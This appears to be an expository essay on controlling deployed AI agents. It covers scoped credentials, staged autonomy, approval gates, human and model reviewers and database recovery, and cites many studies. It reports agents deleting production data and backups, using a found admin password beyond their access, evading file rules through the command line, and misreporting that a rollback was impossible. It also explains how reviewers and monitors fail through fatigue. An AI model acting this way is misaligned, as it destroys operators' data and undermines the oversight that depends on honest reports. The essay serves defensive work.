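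In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, grant them access and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate answers using existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. It imposes no requirements, but buyers can already ask agent providers the questions it raises. NIST's older work on zero trust supplies the general principle that every request should be checked against policy and none should be trusted because of where on the network it came from.

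### Permissions written as rules

Ordinary scopes are coarse. A payment service may offer permission to issue refunds, but it seldom offers one that limits a refund to what the customer paid for a particular lamp. Programmable privileges add such limits by using a program to check the contents of each tool call against written rules.

*Progent* (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. For each tool, a policy states which calls to allow or forbid, with conditions on the values inside the call. The shop could allow the refund tool only when the amount is under $100 and the order number matches the open complaint. Progent applies the policy in ordinary code before the call reaches the tool. When it blocks a call, it can send the agent a message so the agent can try something else. Policies can also change during a task. For example, a policy could allow the email tool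 only after the agent has found the right customer.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. In the first version of the paper, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2% to 2.2%. The revised version reports 0%, and the agents could still do their tasks. These are strong results against attackers who want an action the task doesn't need, but they are weaker evidence about protection from the agent's own mistakes. If a customer has two open complaints and the agent refunds the wrong lamp for $40, the call satisfies every condition in the shop's policy.

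Progent's rules apply to individual calls, while Tallam wants rules based on the whole session. An agent that has read confidential records could then lose the right to email outsiders for the rest of the session. Most policy engines only allow or deny, but Tallam's system can also narrow an agent's permissions or refer the question to a person. In tests of the system's core, authority narrowed correctly along the chain in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. These results show that the rules work as written, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent or shown that people can write good rules for a busy company.

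Companies at least seem to want such controls. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical.

### Four stages of autonomy

A deployer can give a new agent limited access at first, then widen it in stages as evidence builds up.

| Stage | What the support agent does | What its credential permits |
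|---|---|---|
| Read only | Finds the order and summarises the complaint | Reading that customer's records |
| Draft | Proposes a refund and writes a reply | Reading, and saving drafts |
| Act with approval | Issues the refund once a clerk agrees | The one refund that the clerk approved |
| Act alone | Issues the refund and sends the reply | Refunds up to $100, with a daily limit |

The last column matters most. If an agent at the draft stage already has a credential that can issue refunds, only an instruction stops it from issuing them. The shop should withhold the stronger credential until it promotes the agent.

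Promotion should also apply to one kind of action at a time. The same agent might change an order's status without approval, issue refunds with approval, and only draft replies to customers who mention a lawyer. Even the read-only stage carries some risk, because an agent that can read every customer's records can reveal them in a summary, so the first row covers only one customer.

### How many clean runs are enough

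At the draft stage, clerks compare the agent's proposals with what they would have done, and each comparison is a trial. If the agent proposes 300 refunds and all are right, the shop still can't conclude that it is error-free, because 300 trials can easily miss an uncommon error.

If each refund has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the refunds are independent, the probability of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean run just 5% likely:

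(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

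After 300 clean runs, the shop cannot rule out an error rate of 1%, or 100 wrong refunds in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower. The 1% bound means only that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without an error. One mistake in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need around 475 runs to reach the same 1%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions that a real trial can easily break. One is that the trials resemble production. If the shop tests in March, when most complaints concern broken lamps, it learns little about how the agent will perform in December, when customers complain about late gifts and orders sent to the wrong house. A complaint written by an attacker who has studied the agent and wants to fool it is not a random draw from past complaints.

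The trials must also be independent. If the 300 complaints are ten complaints reworded thirty times each, the shop may have closer to ten trials, and the upper bound for ten is 26%. Someone also has to notice the errors. If a tired clerk approves a wrong refund, the shop will count that failure as a clean run.

A subtler problem is that restarting the count after each failure gives an agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If the shop makes some cosmetic change after each failure and starts again, the agent has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The shop should decide the length of the trial beforehand and keep a record of the failed attempts.

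Finally, the agent must stay the same. Mythos 5 used outside access in 39% of Anthropic's scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That change was an improvement, but a deployer cannot assume that the next one will be. A new model, a rewritten standing instruction or an extra tool can each change the error rate, so after any of these the deployer should move the agent back a stage, at least until it has passed a new trial.

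Trials can show whether wrong refunds are rare enough to tolerate, but they are impractical for very rare disasters. In the earlier example, one tool call in a million wrecked the order table. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would need three million clean calls. That would take more than two years at 4,000 calls a day, whereas removing the agent's permission to wreck the table would take an afternoon.

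### What narrow access costs

Companies use agents partly because nobody can predict every step of a task, but whoever issues a narrow credential has to predict many of those steps. An agent that can change only an order's status is stuck when the real fault is a duplicate customer account. If it has to ask for help every few minutes, the company may see little advantage in using it over a script.

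A company can measure the cost of limiting an agent's scope. Suppose 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily complaints need something outside that scope, and a clerk spends six minutes on each. That is five hours of work, or $150 a day at $30 an hour. Paying this is clearly worthwhile to avoid the $8,000 a day that the shop stood to lose from a wrecked order table. The case is weaker when the loss is $200 a day from wrong refunds, and the shop might reasonably let the agent do more.

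The shop can also use its records of what the agent could not do to decide where to widen access. If 40 of the 50 daily handovers concern duplicate accounts, the shop can build a tool that merges two accounts and keeps a copy of both, then put it through the same four stages. For needs that come up once a month, the shop can issue a permission that covers one record and expires within the hour.

This works less well for agents that repair software or infrastructure, since most of their job is finding out what needs changing. A deployer can let such an agent experiment with broad permissions on a staging copy. But some faults appear only under live traffic, and to diagnose them the agent needs broad read access to production, even if it can write almost nowhere. An engineer then has to make the final change, which slows the repair, and the company accepts some risk of a leak because the agent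 has read more than it turned out to need.

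## Checking an action before it takes effect

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person or a fixed rule permits it. An engineer who reviews an agent's repair before applying it to production is acting as one. Credentials determine in advance which operations an agent can perform at all, while at a gate the person or rule checks the actual contents of one proposed operation just before it runs.

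Suppose the lamp shop has a second agent that tidies customer records. A manager asks it to fill in the missing country for 12 new British customers, and it proposes a database update that writes "UK" wherever the country is blank. Its credential permits the update, but 4,100 accounts have a blank country, and many belong to customers outside the UK.

### A tool call at the gate

The gate is ordinary software between the agent and the database. It intercepts the tool call and checks it against the shop's policy, using the call's arguments and its context, such as which agent sent it, which environment it targets and what the agent has already done. The check has four possible outcomes.

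| Outcome | When the shop might choose it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The update names one record from the open task | The database runs it |
| Rewrite as a dry run | The update could match many records | The database counts the matching records and changes nothing |
| Hold | The dry run finds more than 50 records | The update waits for a person |
| Refuse | The update touches payment details | The agent receives a reason, and the database receives nothing |

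Here the gate first does a dry run of the update, which finds 4,100 records, and then holds the update for the manager, who was expecting 12. The manager may be able to edit the update as well as accept or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the action's details before it runs. With return of control, the manager could limit the update to the 12 customers.

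A gate is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its command line, so an agent blocked from reading a file with those tools could still read it from the command line. If only the gate holds the database credential, the agent cannot reach the database any other way. The organization also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a failed gate should block every action wherever regulation requires the checks.

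The refusal message matters too, because the agent uses it to choose its next step. When a reviewer denies a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the system instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. This is better than naming the option for overriding the check, as the message did in the case Madden described.

### Showing the difference

A dry run can show that an update would affect too many records, but the count doesn't show whether they are the right ones. With a staged change, the agent edits a separate copy, and a reviewer sees the old and new values side by side before anything reaches the live system. Similarly, a reviewer can check a draft email before it is sent.

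Many approval prompts show only the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program, which looks harmless even if a malicious component will read the user's private login key when the command runs. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user commits them and shows the agent what each command did. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but YoloFS still held them for the user to decide on. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

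YoloFS covers files on one machine. *Git4Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to databases. An agent creates a branch and changes records there. The branch behaves like a separate copy but initially takes up only a few hundred kilobytes. The database can then list every row that differs and merge the approved changes into the live tables. If a customer has edited the same record in the meantime, the merge detects the conflict instead of letting the later write overwrite the earlier one. *Git4Data* describes a working prototype and reports large gains in speed, but these gains don't show whether reviewers catch more errors.

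Staging is harder when an action affects systems outside the shop. The shop can check a refund's amount and order number beforehand, but it has no copy of the customer's bank account for testing the payment.

### Why single-step rules fail

An agent can leak data through two actions that are each permitted, such as reading a customer's record and then emailing a supplier. A rule that checks only the current tool call cannot catch this, because it treats the email the same way whether or not the agent has just read the record. The shop must therefore either permit the leak or ban one of the two useful actions altogether.

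Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the whole path:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P* is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs. *s*\* is the proposed next step, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

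To prevent leaks, the shop could give each kind of data a sensitivity level. An example policy returns 0 for any step that sends nothing outside. For other steps, it returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. If customer records are level 3 out of 4, an email to a supplier scores 0 before the agent reads a record and 0.75 afterwards. The gate can keep a running record of the highest level instead of rereading the whole path. If one agent reads the record and asks another to send the email, the second agent's own path contains no read, so Σ covers that case.

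The gate then combines the scores from all its policies:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With scores of 0.75 and 0.2, *v* is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8. The organisation sets the thresholds of *v* that decide whether the step passes, pauses for a hint or a human decision, or is blocked.

This formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, which they are not when two policies react to the same fact. Small scores also add up, so fifty policies that each return 1% produce a combined score of nearly 40%, which could block an action that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this build-up. They also say that the scores in their own company's software rate severity and that nobody has checked them against real violation rates, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such emails would be leaks. The paper is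 conceptual and reports no experiments.

The leak policy would give all the support agent's replies a score of 0.75, because the agent reads a customer's record and then emails an outside address for every complaint it settles. The shop would need to add an exception for emails to the customer whose record the agent has read. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in log-only mode before enforcing it, which would reveal this problem on the first day.

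### Proof from independent sources

The steps an agent has taken cannot establish facts the agent never checked, such as whether a storage volume belongs to the staging environment. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring the agent to collect proof of such facts before a high-risk action.

The agent tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of required proofs. The agent asks an independent source for each proof. The source checks one fact and returns an attestation, a statement signed with a secret key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent cannot alter it. Each attestation also includes the identifier and an expiry time, which prevent the agent from using it for another request or saving it for later. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies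 a fixed policy to the attested facts. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a token limited to that action.

For a new version of a program, separate sources might show that the tests passed, that two people approved the code, and that no serious security flaws were found. For a prescription, the sources would cover the patient's record, drug interactions and the prescriber's licence. At PocketOS, such a policy could have required Railway's own records to confirm the volume's environment and a backup service to confirm that a recent copy existed elsewhere. The agent's guess about staging would then not have affected the outcome.

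The hub can verify who signed a statement, but not whether it is true. A fact can also change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time limits the gap. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent can gather every proof for an action nobody wanted, such as a refund on the wrong complaint. The proposal includes a proof of concept and worked examples, but no measurements of delay or errors prevented. Collecting several proofs takes time and engineering work, which is easier to justify for deleting a database than for a $40 refund.

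### Five planes and a time budget

In Tallam's architecture, one plane decides whether to allow an action and four others enforce the decision. The reasoning plane checks the proposed action against the agent's plan, its chain of delegation and the session so far. The identity plane then issues a short-lived credential, the data plane limits which records the agent can access, the network plane controls which services it can contact, and the endpoint plane checks the machine it runs on. By default, the action does not proceed if a required prior check cannot be completed.

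Besides allowing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier steps. Tallam also ties approval to what an action achieves rather than the tool that performs it. If a rule required approval only for emails to outsiders, an agent could avoid it by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the calendar would then send that person the details. A rule requiring approval for any transmission to outsiders would cover both.

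These checks have to keep up with the agent's work. Tallam estimates that a typical action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, mostly spent waiting for the model and the tool. The decision itself takes almost none of that time, but enforcing it takes longer. Tallam estimates under a millisecond for the network plane, tens of milliseconds for issuing a credential and up to hundreds for a live check of the machine. Classifying individual records could take seconds, so Tallam proposes doing much of it in advance. Tallam's tests only simulated these four planes, so the total delay in a real company is unknown.

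Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, set a target of under 100 milliseconds for a gateway to permit, modify, deny or escalate a request. They have not built or tested the gateway. The target is plausible for simple rules, but a person takes far longer to review a request.

### When human review pays

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the probability that a reviewer notices, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

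*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of actions are wrong, a reviewer notices 60% of those, and each review takes eight minutes at $30 an hour, or $4.

| Loss from a wrong action | Average loss prevented per review | Worth $4? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.4 cents | No |
| $3,333 | $4 | Break-even |
| $50,000 | $60 | Yes |

The shop should therefore not pay a clerk to check every $20 refund, but it should have someone check any action that could cost $50,000. The formula leaves out the cost of blocking correct actions. If that happens 1% of the time and each delay costs $10, it adds about ten cents to each review's cost.

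The probability of error, *p*, varies between actions, and a gate can use warning signs to find those most likely to be wrong. If a dry run finds 4,100 records instead of the expected 12, *p* might be 90%. Review would then be worthwhile even for a $20 loss, since it would prevent $10.80 of that loss on average.

An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day and $4 a review, the extra reviews would cost $384 a day.

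The shop can use the same formula to decide when to stop reviewing. With a $50,000 loss, review costs more than it saves once *p* falls below about 0.013%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/*q* clean audits before dropping review, where *q* is the highest error rate at which skipping it is acceptable. That is about 22,500 audits for the $50,000 action and 900 for a $2,000 one. The same arithmetic applies to promoting an agent after a clean trial.

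### What repeated requests do to reviewers

The value of *d* depends heavily on how many requests a reviewer sees. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company stopped asking most users to approve each action by default. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

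The rate fell as the prompts accumulated, as approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, would predict. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer looking after a live database. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run for longer. But neither point easily explains the fall.

With *p* at 0.2% and a $4 review, a drop in *d* from 17% to 5% raises the break-even loss from about $11,800 to $40,000. The drop also means that trivial requests have a cost not included in *c*. If 50 of them come before a $50,000 action, reviewing that action prevents an average of $5 in losses instead of $17.

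Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results in a short session. Of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, 34 had to approve or deny each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and spent about eight seconds on each decision. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see, and the session ended before participants had much time to tire.

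Another group in Yan's study could write rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. Most of the rest went ahead because a participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission. Someone who has clicked "yes" 20 times may just be tired of being asked.

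Reviewers can miss defects even when they pay attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, is another problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy was 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones.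 The result is a reason to have reviewers form a view of an action before they see the agent's explanation, although reading mammograms differs greatly from checking database updates.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue, so the simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe but doesn't measure how often this happens.

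*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that deployers watch for the problem by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the approval. To measure *d* directly, the shop could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a bad request that cannot take effect. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method is likely to overestimate *d*.

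### People, fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules work best when the shop can state exactly what it wants to prevent. A limit of 50 records per update applies the same way every time, takes almost no computation, and persuasion cannot change its result. Rules work badly when they describe the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter meant to stop deletions has to block the usual delete command and countless others with the same effect. A limit on the number of records an update changes avoids this problem because it applies to the result.

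A second model can judge cases that no rule covers. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. A reviewing model can also spare people most interruptions. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use that OpenAI published, agents took 10,000 actions, and 720 of them needed review because they reached outside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, so only three requests reached a person. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were right.

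Ambiguous requests are harder to review. Anthropic had earlier reported that its reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the reviewer on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted target or extent was not. It found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the reviewer did not check file edits. Production mistakes often involve the same ambiguity, as with the request to fill in missing countries, which left the extent of the change unclear.

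How thoroughly a model reviews an agent's work also depends on what it reads about the agent. In *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewing model checked briefs of which 30% contained errors. When its instructions put the error rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no errors got through. The study tested only one model, but a deployer can easily leave claims about the agent's reliability out of the reviewer's instructions.

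People know things that are not in any system. A manager may remember that the blank countries belong to accounts the shop bought from a French competitor, or may realise that the task was a mistake. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A 13.6% detection rate is a reason to doubt this advice, but the company's data suggest that the format of the approval request matters. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely matters of taste, but the rejections show that people were reading the plans.

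Having a person click through the commands that an automatic reviewer approves catches few additional dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the automatic reviewer missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

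The cheapest arrangement for the shop is to let fixed rules settle the clear cases, have a second model judge the rest, and ask a person to review only the few actions that could cause a large or irreversible loss. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, 288 of the support agent's 4,000 daily tool calls would need review, but only about one would reach a person. The real numbers could be several times higher because a shop's calls differ from a programmer's. Even with ten requests a day, the manager would have time to read the list of changed records before approving each one.

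## Recovering a database after a wrong write

A manager who reads every list of changed records will still occasionally approve a wrong update. The shop's chances of getting its old data back then depend on what it set up before the mistake. There are five common layers for reversing a wrong write.

| Layer | What it restores | Typical time | Agent error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction rollback | Changes that the database has not yet made permanent | Usually under a second | Committing the change |
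| Soft delete | A deleted table or volume, complete | Seconds to minutes | Overwriting values instead of deleting them |
| Point-in-time recovery | The database as it stood just before the error | Minutes to hours | Deleting the logs |
| Snapshot | The database as it stood at the last copy | Minutes to hours | Deleting the snapshots along with the database |
| Off-site backup under separate credentials | The last copy sent off site | Hours to days | Writing a wrong value that spreads to every later backup |

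A transaction is a group of changes that the database either commits, making them all permanent, or discards. An agent that updates 4,100 records inside a transaction and sees the count can still roll everything back before committing. But many database tools commit each statement automatically, which leaves nothing to roll back. A soft delete hides data and permanently removes it only after a set time.

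Point-in-time recovery combines a full copy of the database with a log of every later change. An administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment before the wrong write. Without the log, the administrator can only return the database to the time of the copy. An agent with full control of the production account cannot delete an off-site backup that has its own login.

### What databases undo by default

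Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how well several of these layers work. Their team makes a database tool and also sells a commercial product.

In the first part of the study, scripts rather than an AI model applied 22 typical mistakes to four databases. Without preparation, none of the four could undo a committed mistake. They differed only when a script dropped (deleted) a table inside a transaction and then rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before dropping a table, so the rollback did nothing. An agent that drops a table inside a transaction as a test, planning to roll back, would therefore lose the table on MySQL but not on PostgreSQL.

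The researchers then set up the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. The number of mistakes that caused permanent loss fell to zero on all four databases, from 17 of 21 applicable mistakes on PostgreSQL, for example. This shows that the backup procedures work, but not how much recent data a busy database would lose, because nothing else had written to the databases between the backup and the mistake. PostgreSQL and MariaDB leave the necessary logging off by default. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one mistake survived the recovery because the backup covered only the application's data.

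In the second part, the researchers gave tasks to live agents running on small open models. The Cassandra database automatically copies a table before emptying or dropping it. Agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials, and the automatic copies restored all of them. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, and recovery reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17. However, the researchers attempted recovery within seconds. An operator who noticed the drop ten minutes later would have lost the table. Neither feature covers updates or the deletion of individual rows.

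Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, but these undo features work the same way whichever model sends the command.

Agents often destroyed backups stored beside the data. Across the nine databases, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these agents had been told to remove everything the application didn't use. The rest had to free disk space, and a large unused table was an obvious thing to delete.

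Separate credentials help only if the agent can't find them. The researchers left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. The password appeared in the results of 106 trials in which the agent had restricted access, and the agent used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that its own account could not make.

### What Railway changed

At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which, unlike the dashboard, had no soft delete. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any authenticated request immediately and customers' deployment scripts relied on this. The dashboard was for people, who sometimes click the wrong button. An agent can guess wrong as a person does, but it sends its requests through the API, which was built for scripts.

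Railway had documented the difference between API and dashboard deletions. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one through the same API operation. The customer asked on Railway's support forum whether any backup existed (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that only dashboard deletions came with a 48-hour window and an emailed restoration link. The reply did not mention the off-site disaster backups that Abdelwahab later said Railway keeps for every customer. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and a person could easily have made this mistake.

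After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to API deletions, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting a volume's backups, which had seemed to disappear with the volume.

If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the new delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before staff who are off for the weekend would notice. The delay also covers only volume deletion, so an agent with the database's password can still empty every table.

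### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is how much recent data an organisation may lose, measured as a period of time. The recovery time is how long restoration may take. Organisations usually set a target for each and choose backups that meet both.

Suppose the shop's database takes 120 writes a minute and the shop makes a snapshot every hour. If the database fails just before the next snapshot, the shop loses 60 × 120 = 7,200 writes. If the shop also copies the log off site every minute, it loses at most about 120 writes.

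Both figures assume that someone notices the failure immediately. If an agent makes a wrong update at 10:05 and nobody sees it until 14:05, the snapshots from 11:00 onwards all contain the error. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot discards 245 minutes of work, or 29,400 writes. Replaying the log to 10:04 recovers only the first four minutes of that work and still loses the four hours of good writes made after the error.

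Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the deletion of the DataTalks.Club database. The database made a snapshot at 2 a.m. each night, and he looked for one at about 11 p.m. Even if the latest snapshot had survived, his recovery point would have been about 21 hours old.

Before copying any data, someone has to find out what happened and locate a good copy, so recovery takes longer than the copying alone. Copying a 500-gigabyte database at 200 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes. At PocketOS, reaching someone who could restore the data took far longer than restoring it.

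The agent may not be much help in finding out what happened. Kaya and colleagues found that in about 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. They recommend comparing the database with an earlier state instead. Lemkin's Replit agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent.

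### A wrong value found weeks later

People soon notice a missing table, but they can overlook a plausible wrong value for weeks. Even a check designed to detect damage can miss some. Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth row as protected and checked whether those rows survived. In 19 of 612 trials of a task to repair a failing revenue report, the agents deleted live orders without touching a marked row. The researchers found these deletions only by reading transcripts.

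Suppose the manager had approved the update that wrote "UK" into 4,100 blank country fields, and nobody noticed the error for three weeks. At 120 writes a minute, restoring the old snapshot would discard about 3.6 million later writes to repair 4,100 fields.

| What the database holds after three weeks | Number | Right repair |
|---|---|---|
| Affected accounts with no later correction | 3,850 | Make the country blank again |
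| Affected accounts whose owners have since entered the right country | 250 | Keep the new value |
| Orders that the tax program processed using the wrong field | 300 | Check, and recalculate where necessary |
| Tax report that includes those orders | 1 | Produce it again |
| Other customers' new orders and changes | Millions | Keep |

To make a targeted correction, the shop first restores the old snapshot beside the live database instead of over it. The live database alone can't show which accounts were blank, because they now look the same as the accounts of genuine British customers. The shop compares the two copies to find the 4,100 accounts and leaves out the 250 that their owners have corrected.

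It then finds the 300 orders and the tax report using a record of dependent writes, which links each later write to the values it depended on. If 120 of the orders went to British addresses, their tax was correct anyway, and the shop needs to recalculate only the other 180.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies the same method to the stored memories of AI agents. It traces the steps that used a faulty memory, keeps those with independent support, and reruns affected steps that bear on the answer. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an older database algorithm, Delete and Rederive, which removes everything the change might have affected and then restores whatever the remaining data still supports.

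Repair is limited by what was recorded. A database's recovery log lists writes but usually not reads, so it would not show that the tax program had used the country field. *MemTX* (2026), another system for repairing agents' memories, has the same limit and can't repair a conclusion if nobody recorded where it came from. The survey suggests combining declared dependencies with observed reads and writes, and rechecking more widely when the effects are uncertain. If a colleague has exported the customer list to a spreadsheet, the shop may have to find out by asking staff.

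### Working on a branch

The shop can avoid some repairs by letting the agent work on a database branch, as in *Git4Data*, and deleting the branch if the work is bad. At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025).

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains why a long transaction is a poor substitute. The database has to keep old versions of changed rows while the transaction stays open, and a transaction can't hold several alternatives side by side for someone to compare.

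Ang and colleagues tested branching with five simulated jobs, including software development, data cleaning and a simulation with 1,000 branches. None of the six systems finished all five within the two-hour limit for each job. Neon allowed only 20 live branches at a time and completed 25 of the 100 software development steps. Dolt, a database modelled on git, finished that job, but its reads slowed badly as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) also reports that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

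These results matter less to a shop that needs one branch for one risky update and can tolerate a minute's wait. Merging is a bigger obstacle. Ang and colleagues found that only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches. Without merging, the shop would have to rerun the approved change on the live database, where the data may have changed since.

### Research on undo for agents

Several research systems treat an agent's whole task as a transaction. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them with a new action, such as cancelling a booking.

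Reversing an action often requires information that the action destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore requires each tool to save that information before it acts, for example by copying a database before dropping it. The system deletes the saved information once the task commits, so it can't help reverse an error that someone finds weeks later. SagaLLM, a 2025 system that *POLAR* (2026) describes, instead has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, so those actions can contain mistakes.

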